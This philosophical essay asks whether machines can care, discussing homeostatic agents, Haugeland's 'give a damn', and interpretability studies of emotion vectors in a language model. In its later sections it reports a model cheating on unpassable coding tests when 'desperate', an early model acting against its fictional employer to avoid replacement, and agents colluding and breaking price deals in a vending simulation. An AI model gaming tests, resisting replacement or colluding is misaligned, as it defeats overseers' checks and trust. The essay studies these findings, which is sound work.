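Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* describes how different cells are from familiar machines. The chemistry of life happens in water, at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The parts of a cell are too weak to overcome this "molecular storm", so they work by nudging its random motion in useful directions. He thinks that life could hardly have begun at any other scale, and that there may never have been a simple metabolism.

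Simulating all this would be extremely expensive. A bacterium has about three million protein molecules. If water hits each of them a trillion times a second, the simulation has to calculate

3 × 10⁶ × 10¹² = 3 × 10¹⁸

collisions for every second of the bacterium's life. The largest supercomputers perform roughly this many arithmetic operations in a second, and each collision would take many operations.

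When CGF says he can "just simulate" biology, however, he means reproducing what it does, not every molecular collision. Engineers can predict the pressure in a tyre without tracking the air molecules. CGF says a robot can check its battery where an animal senses sugar in its blood, and that software can reproduce the effects of adrenaline. He expects that even simulated cells will be unnecessary. The amount of computation a complete simulation needs is an objection to his view only if caring depends on details that his simpler version leaves out, and nobody has identified such a detail.

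The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that even a detailed simulation of a brain may not be conscious, because he suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a program that simulates an adding machine really does add. If caring is defined by how a system responds to things, then a program that simulates caring really cares, provided it can act on the thing it is supposed to care about. If caring requires experience, Seth's doubt about consciousness applies to caring too.

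Godfrey-Smith also writes mainly about experience, but one of his points applies directly to care. Bacteria control their genes through chemical steps that work much like "and", "or" and "not" in a computer program. He thinks it matters that these steps help keep the bacterium going, and he thinks the same logic without any "metabolic point" would be a different sort of thing. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on without benefiting from the heat. He leaves open whether people could build artefacts that obtain energy and maintain themselves in other ways. If they could, his point would help guide attempts to build an AI that cares.

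### Caring without pleasure or pain

A mother who is fast asleep still cares about her son, so caring doesn't require feeling something at every moment. But it might require the ability to feel. If she woke to find her son hurt and felt nothing, people would wonder whether she really cared. If caring does require the ability to feel, nothing can matter to a being that has no experiences.

Chalmers considers a narrower version of the question by imagining beings who see, hear and think consciously but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping other people. Chalmers argues that it would be monstrous to kill one to shorten your journey to work, so the capacity for pleasure and suffering can't be the only thing that gives a being moral status.

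That conclusion is about whether Vulcans matter to us, which is different from whether anything matters to them. Imagine a Vulcan doctor who works all night to save a patient, tries a new treatment when the first one fails, and gives up her holiday to continue. When the patient dies, she feels no grief, but she studies the case so she can save the next one. How her patients fare certainly moves her to act. Someone who says she doesn't care needs to explain what is missing besides the feeling.

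The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio studied patients whose brain damage had dulled their emotions but left their intelligence largely intact. They could discuss choices sensibly but often made disastrous ones in their own lives. So people seem to need emotion to act well on what they know. This doesn't show that every possible mind would, since a mind without emotion, like a Vulcan's, might set priorities in another way.

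Vulcans are conscious, so they don't show that a machine without any experience could care. Masi separates "functional AGI", which would perform as well as a person, from "phenomenal AGI", which would also have subjective experience. He doubts that symbols could mean anything to a purely functional AGI. If he is right, its goals might look like concern for a patient without being about the patient from the system's own point of view.

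On a purely functional account, caring does not require feeling. It consists of keeping track of how someone is doing, acting when they need help, looking for other ways to help when the usual one fails, and making some sacrifice to do so. An unconscious machine could care about a patient in this sense. The patient's safety depends on these dispositions. Experience matters to whether the machine could suffer and whether its care is worth having as companionship.

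### Rewards for keeping a body in balance

Engineers have tried to build some of these supposed requirements into machines. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, an agent has internal quantities such as energy and temperature. Each has a set point, the value the agent should keep it close to. In a simple version, the agent's distance from its set points is

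D = √Σᵢ(hᵢ* − hᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the current value of each quantity and hᵢ* is its set point. The reward is the amount by which an action reduces that distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot has a battery at 50% with a set point of 80%, and a motor at 80 °C with a set point of 40 °C. Counting each percentage point and each degree equally, its distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50. It can do one of the following:

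| Action | Battery | Motor | New distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 80% | 80 °C | 40 | 10 |
| Rest | 50% | 50 °C | 31.6 | 18.4 |
| Keep working | 40% | 90 °C | 64 | −14 |

The robot should rest first. Charging after that reduces its distance from 31.6 to 10, a reward of 21.6, which is more than twice the reward for charging before resting. So the value of an action depends on the state of the body, as the value of a meal depends on how hungry you are.

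This is still ordinary reinforcement learning with a particular kind of reward. If D₀ is the starting distance and γ is the discount on later rewards, the total reward works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all later distances small. The design gives Demski the reward signal he wanted, one that makes a machine look after its body. But the robot could still wirehead by making its battery gauge show 80% when the battery is nearly flat.

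Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) report in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents which use their internal states to choose between policies have outperformed standard designs, especially in complex environments. They also propose a functional account of feeling, in which an agent is in a negative state when it predicts that it has become less likely to survive. That state can prompt it to revise its plans or its model of the world. A robot could easily calculate this change in its chance of survival, but someone who thinks care requires experience will say that the calculation doesn't make the robot feel anything.

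### A network that its own inputs can change

In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that could be damaged, with a process like homeostasis and something like feelings to guide them. They wanted a machine to have more at stake than a number labelled "energy". They later tested part of the idea in software with Hartmut Neven of Google. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), the three criticize earlier systems in which designers told an agent to keep some arbitrary value within a range. In their own experiment, the images a network classifies can change how well the network learns.

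The network reads handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which starts at 0.005, determines how much it changes after each example. After every hundredth image, it can "ingest" or reject the digit it has just read. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises the learning rate by 0.0005, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowers it by the same amount. Before choosing, the program tests two copies of the network on up to 100 recent images, one at the current rate and one at the rate that ingesting would produce. If the new rate gives 82 correct answers and the current rate gives 79, the network ingests the digit.

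The experimenters made the task harder by swapping labels during training. After one swap, for example, the network had to call every 0 a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". They ran each condition 20 times and compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate changed at random. With no swaps, the constant rate was best. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse with up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one continued to improve.

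The experimenters attribute this to vulnerability, because a network that misreads a digit can make a bad decision about its own learning rate. But in their published pseudocode, the rate changes in the direction the network predicted, so if the network misreads a 3 as an 8, it gets the effect of an 8. A misreading can therefore limit the network's options but can't injure it unexpectedly.

Another, simpler explanation for the result is that a network needs to learn faster when the labels keep changing, and a constant learning rate didn't allow this. A fairer test would include a network that could raise or lower its rate whenever this improved its accuracy, regardless of which digit it had just processed. If that network did as well, making the rate depend on the digits would have contributed nothing. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with ADAM, a standard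 technique for adjusting how fast a network learns.

They say their network's object is "simply to keep playing the game", not just to maximize a reward. But the game doesn't end if the network makes poor choices. The network only classifies digits less accurately, and its designers wrote the rule that makes it favor accuracy. The experiment shows that a program can usefully regulate its own learning, but it doesn't test whether having a life to lose produces care.

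### From looking after yourself to looking after others

Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents that can suffer permanent harm, and argue that such agents could come to care about others. They call an agent "mortal" if it can enter a state it can't recover from and nobody resets it. They call an agent "sensitive" if things in the world can change its sensors, its means of acting or its policy. By this definition, a program is sensitive to a cosmic ray that corrupts its memory, even if the program does nothing in response. Sahil would call the program sensitive only if it responded caringly.

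This kind of mortality can't affect what an agent does until the agent learns or infers that it can die. Suppose engineers run two identical copies of the server program and delete the backups of one. Only that copy can now die, but both will act the same way unless someone tells them about the deletion or trains them differently.

The paper proposes that the agent protect itself by increasing its "empowerment", roughly the range of future states it can bring about. If the effects of its actions are fully predictable, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach. A robot that can get to four rooms has log₂4 = 2 bits of empowerment. A dead robot has only one possible future, so it has log₂1 = 0 bits. If a partner can open heavy doors and give the robot access to 16 rooms, the robot has log₂16 = 4 bits, which gives it a good reason to keep the partner working.

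The paper argues that agents with shared risks will often find cooperation better than control, and may come to treat reliable partners as part of themselves. But the robot would have just as many options if it locked its partner up beside the doors. It would also have no reason to repair a partner that could no longer open the doors, or to keep one once it could open them itself. This makes empowerment a poor basis for care in an AI that becomes much more capable than people.

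The paper's own evidence suggests a different foundation for caring. In one experiment it describes, two agents each had to keep their internal states in balance to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition didn't help, but they began to help when their own drive included how far their partner was from its set points.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose one agent is 10 units from its set points and its hungry partner is 40 units from its own. If the agent gives away some food, its distance rises to 12 and its partner's falls to 25. If only its own distance counts, the reward for sharing is 10 − 12 = −2, so it keeps the food. If both distances count, the reward is (10 + 40) − (12 + 25) = 13, so it shares.

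Both agents had a life to lose in both conditions, so having one didn't produce care for the partner, and neither did information about the partner's needs. The agents helped because the designers had changed the reward. The paper also mentions an experiment in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move about more. That agent had no explicit goal of helping, but its designers had included the pet's states among those whose variety it was trying to increase.

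Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent driven to preserve itself might resist being shut down, but they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Man and colleagues mention a proposal to deal with selfish machines by giving them more feelings, so that they can understand others' feelings. The two-agent experiment suggests that understanding wouldn't be enough, and that designers would also have to connect the machine's drive to other people's welfare.

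Designers might not need to give the agent a drive to preserve itself. If only the partner's distance counted in the example above, the agent would get 40 − 25 = 15 for sharing its food, which is more than it gets when its own needs count too. Such an agent would protect itself only as far as this helped its partner. Jonas would say it served its designers' purpose and had none of its own, however well it looked after the partner. But then we could no longer use his requirement to predict how the machine will behave.

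## Whether intelligence requires care, and what current AI systems show

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that a machine that cares about nothing can't fully think about anything. He said in a documentary about Martin Heidegger, quoted in the blog post *Do ogregores give a damn?* (2023), "The trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn." His reasoning is the best philosophical support for Sahil's first premise, that relevant intelligence needs referentiality, because he treats caring as part of what it takes to know something.

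### How being right could depend on caring

In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland asks how anything can be about anything. A street map is about a city because people drew it and use it that way, so its aboutness, or "intentionality", comes from them. He thinks human minds have original intentionality, which they don't get from anyone else. He argues that a thought can be about a thing only if the thing can make the thought wrong, because a thought that couldn't be wrong couldn't be right either. People put their claims at risk in this way only if they give a damn whether the claims fit the facts.

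Haugeland's main example is science. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was drifting away from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They cared enough about the mismatch to look for an explanation instead of just recording it, and in 1846 they found Neptune, whose gravity was pulling Uranus off course. Haugeland calls this ordinary responsibility. Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, but the extra planet that astronomers proposed to explain it didn't exist, and they eventually gave up Newton's theory for Einstein's. Haugeland thinks that scientists must sometimes be ready to abandon a whole framework in this way, and he is confident that computers can't take such responsibility.

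Haugeland explains well why science needs people who care about the truth, but it is less clear that all thought requires such care. On the teleosemantic account, nerve endings can misrepresent temperature without caring about getting it right. Haugeland leaves room for this. He claims only that responsibility is necessary for the kind of intentionality distinctive of people, so a machine might have a simpler kind.

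Haugeland also told Pagondiotis that people can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to say that someone who refuses on grounds of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule. Language models now refuse many requests. Haugeland could say that they refuse because of their training, but people also learn what to refuse from parents and teachers. He doesn't explain in the interview how an upbringing differs from training.

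The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed a similar view in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Melanie Mitchell explains his distinction between reckoning and judgment in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Reckoning is skill at calculation, which AI systems already have, while judgment is fair and open-minded thought that rests on an ethical commitment to the world. Smith thought that an intelligent system must distinguish appearance from reality, care about the difference, and defer to the world when its representations fail.

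If a ship's chart shows 20 metres of water but the depth sounder reads three, a captain who cares about her ship will slow down, take another measurement and look for breaking waves, rather than just average the two numbers. She does this because she knows that both the chart and the sounder are only guides to the sea.

A navigation program could do some of this with a simple calculation. If it estimates a 20% chance of hitting a rock and counts an accident as a loss of 100, carrying on has an expected loss of 20. If it counts the delay from taking another measurement as a loss of only 5, it will measure. It needs a goal that an accident would ruin, such as delivering cargo, but it doesn't need to care about the crew.

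Smith could answer that somebody had to give the program the categories "depth", "rock" and "accident". He called dividing the world into such things "registration", and thought it was the most important task of intelligence. If the captain hears an odd scraping noise, she investigates before she knows what kind of problem it is, because she cares about the ship and not just about rocks. The program may have no category for scraping noises. The server program that ignored its failing power supply had the same weakness. To overcome it, a machine would need broad concerns and the ability to form new categories, but a broad concern for the cargo might be enough.

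### Caring about something and caring about people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. The standard example is an AI that is far more capable than any person and has only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible.

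This thesis is compatible with the claim that intelligence requires caring about something, but not with the claim that it requires caring about people. The paperclip-maker would have good reason to check its charts, abandon theories that fail and investigate strange noises, since mistakes would mean fewer paperclips. Haugeland's example of science doesn't show that intelligence requires caring about people, because an astronomer can care about Mercury's orbit and neglect his children. Smith's definition of judgment includes ethical commitment, so by that definition the paperclip-maker would only be reckoning. It could still be dangerous, and Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that require judgment.

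*Do ogregores give a damn?* goes further and argues that a paperclip-maker does give a damn, because it has a goal. On this view, anything that acts to bring about some states and avoid others gives a damn by definition, whether or not it feels anything. Companies qualify, since they act to survive and grow. The post recommends judging whether something gives a damn by its behaviour, because we can't be sure about anyone else's inner life.

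This is a fair reply to the claim that no machine could ever care about anything, but it sets such a low standard for caring that even a bacterium might meet it. Haugeland had in mind the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. A tobacco company can pursue survival for a century without asking whether it should, though its managers might ask. So a system with a goal has something at stake in getting the facts right, but it may not be able to take responsibility for the goal.

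Mitchell also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who said that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". That would be reassuring if robots had no goals, but a robot that doesn't care about people could still care about something else that power would help it get.

### Capable performance

If "relevant intelligence" means capable performance, Haugeland's interview describes a useful early test. In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out how hard it would be for a computer to translate "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that boxes fit in playpens and not in fountain pens. But if the sentence before it is "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. Haugeland said that researchers worked on such problems for at least a generation and their results were "never better than dismal".

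Haugeland was talking about programs that followed explicit rules, which he thought failed mainly because they left out perception and physical skill. He thought language and these skills depend on each other so closely that neither could be what it is without the other. Today's language models usually interpret Bar-Hillel's sentences correctly, and many learned to do so from text alone. Haugeland could reply that the people who wrote the text had the skills. Even so, a system can apparently get much of the benefit of these skills without having them.

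In *Questioning Computationalism*, FGF predicts that a machine of the usual design could learn to handle situations it had seen many times but "couldn't creatively solve problems". CGF replies that ChatGPT could already write about Harry Potter in the style of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and that what matters is how well a system combines familiar ideas in a new situation. Mitchell mentions much more impressive achievements, including gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and predictions of protein structure, and counts them all as reckoning.

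That response could make the claim impossible to refute. In the 1920s, 14 experts defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking, problem-solving, learning and adapting to new surroundings, and AI systems now do all of these to some degree. If every success is reclassified as reckoning once an AI achieves it, no performance could show that intelligence doesn't need care. Smith drew his distinction before current language models existed, so he wasn't changing the definition to exclude them. But he didn't explain how to tell in advance which tasks require judgment.

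A model's errors may be more revealing than its successes. FGF compares a language model that makes things up to a patient with anosognosia, who may insist that a paralysed arm works and invent reasons for not moving it. CGF points out that anosognosia results from brain damage, which suggests that models may lack a component engineers could add, rather than a living body. Sahil concedes in a footnote that the comparison isn't evidence for FGF.

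A lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay described firms that had submitted citations to court cases that an AI had invented. The model had no stake in whether the cases existed, so this looks like a clear example of reckoning without judgment. The lawyers also failed to check the cases, even though a false citation can end a career. Being able to care about the truth therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will check it.

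Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, turns Haugeland's phrase "give a damn" into a list of abilities. Someone who gives a damn about the truth commits to claims, remembers them, notices when they conflict with each other or with new evidence, corrects them when they are wrong, and can explain all this to other people. Rousse argues that current language models fail this standard because they often apologize and change a correct answer when a user challenges it without giving a reason. A system that stood by its claims would sometimes ask for evidence or refuse to change its answer.

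He also suggests that models may give way because people preferred agreeable answers, so training with human feedback rewarded deferring to the user. A test could show whether different training would help. Testers could challenge 100 of a model's correct answers without giving a reason, and 100 of its wrong answers with good evidence. A model that changes 80 answers in each group is responding to pressure, while one that changes five of the correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones is responding mostly to evidence.

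A good score would not satisfy Rousse. When a model outputs "You are right, I was mistaken", it may only be producing a suitable reply, which he distinguishes from withdrawing a claim because the facts have shown it to be false. One observable difference he gives is that, in ordinary use, a correction the model accepts in one conversation does not carry over to the next. Engineers can address this by giving the model a lasting record of what it has claimed and why it revised those claims. If the record made the model reliable, the remaining difference would matter to whether the model counts as a believer, but very little to how well it performs.

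Sahil's first premise is therefore weak if "relevant intelligence" means capable performance. A mind probably needs some kind of concern for accuracy to cope when its assumptions fail. But training and ordinary goals can supply part of that concern, and nobody has shown that they can't supply the rest.

### Care or a good imitation

Sharing human concerns is different, because a system might say everything a caring person would say and still not care. In *Questioning Computationalism*, CGF asks FGF to name something a model couldn't do. FGF suggests an honest conversation in which the model says what it really thinks. CGF replies that researchers could examine the model's internal states, compare them with what it says about itself, and train it until the two agree. FGF calls this "magic and fairy dust", because without a theory of reference, researchers can't tell whether their tools have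 found a belief.

Sahil has proposed calling conversation with a chatbot "talkizing", by analogy with rationalizing. A commenter on *What, if not agency?* asked whether any test could distinguish talkizing from talking, apart from checking what the speaker is made of, and the same question is worth asking about care.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have since looked inside a model for something close to this. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 171 words for emotions and had the model write 12 stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, which comes to 205,200 stories. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and calculated, for each emotion,

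v(emotion) = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all emotions.

The researchers removed some patterns that also appeared in neutral text, which left an "emotion vector" for each word. They could measure how strongly each vector was active. They could also add it to the model's activity, which they call steering, to see what changed.

The vectors respond to meaning, not just emotional words. When a user says how many milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol they have taken, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose becomes more dangerous, even though only the number changes. The vectors also affect what the model chooses. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used its choices to rate the activities the way chess players are rated. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average,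 and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

So internal patterns connect the model's warm or worried words to its choices. But a pattern that represents love needn't produce concern for a person's interests. In one test, a frightened user said that their paintings predicted disasters. The model normally replied that people remember the coincidences and forget the paintings that didn't come true, and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" vector, the model told the user to think of the paintings as a profound gift. This reply sounded more affectionate, but it left the frightened user with a false belief.

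The normal reply is better evidence of something like care, because it puts the user's interests ahead of pleasing them. Training seems to have strengthened this tendency. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a user who has stopped talking to most people and prefers talking to the AI. Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, the model said it was honoured by the user's trust, then gently raised the isolation. Afterwards, it went straight to its concern about the isolation.

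Imitation and care aren't exclusive, so calling the second reply a better imitation doesn't rule out care. Many children learn to comfort people by copying their parents, and we don't conclude that they never come to care. It is more useful to ask how far the behaviour extends beyond the cases in which it was learned. Suppose a user asks for a cheerful birthday message to his father and mentions that his father has stopped taking his heart tablets because they make him tired. A model that has learned only to sound kind will write a warm message, while one that keeps track of how people fare will also mention the tablets to the user. If it does this across many unfamiliar situations, even when the user would prefer not to hear it, calling it imitation no longer helps us predict its behaviour.

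An AI might still feel nothing. Rousse considers a hypothetical system that behaves with dependable moral competence but can't give a damn because it has no experiences. Neither the birthday test nor emotion vectors can show whether this description fits, which matters to people who think care requires feeling.

### Whether a model can get desperate

FGF says that a machine made in the usual way "couldn't get desperate" and couldn't love or hate, because these feelings go through the body's cells. Sofroniew and colleagues tested something close to this by giving Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell when its cheating solution passed.

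Steering showed that the pattern helped cause the cheating. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers weakened the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they strengthened it. It cheated about 65% of the time when they suppressed the "calm" vector and about 10% when they strengthened it. Even with the "desperate" vector strengthened, some of the model's reasoning was composed and methodical while it cut corners.

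Claude has no cells, but it has a state that repeated failure produces and that makes it abandon its usual standards. If that is what desperation is, FGF was wrong that desperation requires cells. The researchers say the finding doesn't show that the model feels anything. FGF could also accept the finding and deny that the model has anything to be desperate about.

Another possible answer from FGF is that the model may only be representing the desperation of a fictional programmer, which would fit Sahil's phrase "stuck in simulation". The same vectors become active when the model reads or writes about a desperate character, and Anthropic's researchers compare the assistant, Claude, to a character that the model is writing about. But even if the assistant is only a character, it can edit real computer files, unlike a character in a novel, so its desperation affects files that real people use.

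The researchers also found that emotion vectors are mostly local: they reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, and don't continuously track the assistant's emotional state. This doesn't rule out care, which needn't be active at every moment. A model's disposition to care could lie in its fixed parameters and produce the right response whenever the subject comes up. The model can also look back at earlier parts of a conversation to recover what was at stake. It has more trouble matching human care after the conversation ends, when a person would keep worrying and look for news the next day.

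### Self-defence inside a story

The remaining meaning of "relevant intelligence" is acting effectively on one's own behalf. Sahil makes his clearest prediction here, that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves well. According to *What, if not agency?*, an otherwise superintelligent system might know what it had to do to protect itself but manage only a "caricature of self-defense", playing the part without really trying.

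He doesn't deny that models sometimes resist being shut down. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the emotion vector study, reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted against its fictional employer in 22% of test runs to avoid being replaced. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely behaves this way.

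Some of the details fit Sahil's view. When the researchers strongly activated the "anger" vector, the model lashed out and destroyed its own bargaining position. It was also like sim-you in that it was defending a character's job in an invented company, while the computers that ran the model were in no danger. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which suggests that a model can be confused about even basic facts of its own situation.

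But the testers wrote the story, and the model had no information about any other threat. It acted on the danger it was told about, as a person would. To test whether a model would protect the hardware it runs on, testers would have to give it accurate information about the hardware and a reason to care whether that hardware kept running.

A commenter on *What, if not agency?* thinks the debate about substrates is mostly a distraction, because there is a simpler explanation for why models let people shut them down. The usual argument that a capable agent will resist shutdown assumes that the agent has long-term goals for the world. If a language model aims only to complete its present task, it has little reason to stay switched on afterwards, just as a translator who will finish her last page in ten minutes has no professional reason to mind if the office closes next month. The commenter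 expected this to change within a decade as models took on longer work.

The commenter's explanation and Sahil's lead to different predictions about an agent that has to work for a year. If models have lacked only long-term goals, an agent with a year-long task should start looking after whatever it needs to finish, such as its money, its records and its access to a computer. Sahil would expect it to do this badly until someone had slowly integrated it with those things. The commenter's explanation also requires the agent to understand what it depends on, so one failure wouldn't show which explanation is right. If agents got steadily better at this as tasks got longer, without engineers changing how they connected models to their hardware, that would support the commenter's explanation.

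### A year of selling snacks

When a reader asked what evidence would count against Sahil's view, Demski suggested in the comments on *Questioning Computationalism* that the view might imply a prediction about Vending-Bench 2. In this test, created by the company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a year in simulation.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to order stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers and pay daily fees over many millions of tokens. It also has to deal with suppliers who try to take advantage of it, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, assuming about $206 a day for 302 days. Epoch AI says even the top models make only a small fraction of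 this.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports another Andon Labs test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a year and could email each other under false names. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Because rivals drive down prices, this isn't directly comparable to the estimate for a strong human strategy, which is more than five times as high. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it.

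An average score can hide the occasional severe failures that Sahil expects of systems that lack integration. An agent that finishes five runs with $10,000 each has the same average as one that finishes four with $12,500 and loses everything in the fifth. To test his prediction, one would look at the worst runs and at whether an agent recovered from its mistakes.

It would also help to know why an agent made a bad decision. GPT-5.6 Sol may have broken its own agreement to trick its rivals or because it lost track of a plan. Tricking them would be a competent way to pursue its goal, while losing track would be closer to what Sahil predicts.

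He could account for even a perfect score by saying that a model stuck in simulation should do well in a simulation. The business is simulated, the agent's computer isn't at risk, and the money matters only because of the instructions. A low score might show only that the model is bad at business. The test therefore bears on his view only if he says beforehand what result he expects and why.

Real shops avoid part of this problem. In Project Vend, which IntuitionLabs describes as a collaboration between Andon Labs and Anthropic, an AI agent runs a small shop for real customers. By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers send them requests through Slack. When an agent asks for help with ordering or physical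 tasks such as restocking, Andon Labs may provide it for a fee.

An agent in this position can't succeed by telling a convincing story, because the machine will be empty if nobody restocks it. The agent also has to recognize what it can't do and pay somebody to do it. But its survival is still separate from the shop's. Andon Labs decides what happens to the agent if the business fails, and people still maintain the computers even if it succeeds.

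### Who is doing the caring?

The reader who asked for evidence suspected that no result would be enough. Some users had run a "#keep4o" campaign to stop OpenAI from withdrawing its model GPT-4o, but the reader assumed that Sahil wouldn't count this as self-defence by the model. The reader also worried that FGF would keep saying humans were "doing the important work" until they were all dead.

Sahil would be right about the campaign. People also raise money to save old cathedrals, but that doesn't mean the cathedrals are defending themselves. The campaign would count as self-defence only if GPT-4o had tried to bring it about. But Demski admits to a similar worry. He says an AI that needed nobody would have to replace the whole global economy, so people who agree with Sahil could dismiss anything less as "dependence on humans".

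Sahil once seemed to reject the demand for evidence. He wrote in a footnote that "evidence" is not what one will get here, and that his view changes what people notice and how they build things. Demski replied that this was like asking travellers to visit a distant island without giving them a reason to buy a ticket, and asked whether it sounded like wireheading. Demski later withdrew the accusation as unfair, since he thinks Sahil's position makes plenty of empirical predictions. He said the group would spend the spring of 2026 listing them.

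The predictions will need dates. *What, if not agency?* says that Sahil doesn't expect AI to become competent at protecting itself and seeking power in the next few years, but a footnote says the delay could last months, years or decades. With a range that wide, neither an early success nor a late one would count against him.

Dependence on humans needn't make the prediction untestable, because depending on people's labour is different from depending on their concern. An adult with appendicitis who notices the pain, calls an ambulance and agrees to the operation is still looking after herself, even though a surgeon does the work. A baby with appendicitis depends on its parents to notice that something is wrong.

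The same comparison would work for AI agents that run on real servers. Suppose two agents each have a budget and permission to hire human technicians, who carry out every repair, and each server develops 20 different kinds of fault over a year. One agent notices 17 of the faults, including several that it never met in training, and pays for the repairs before anything fails. The other notices three, and its owners find the rest. Both agents depend equally on human labour, but only the first looks after its server. If ordinary models began to behave like the first agent without any special effort to integrate them with their hardware, Sahil's prediction would be wrong, even though the agents still needed people to do the repairs.
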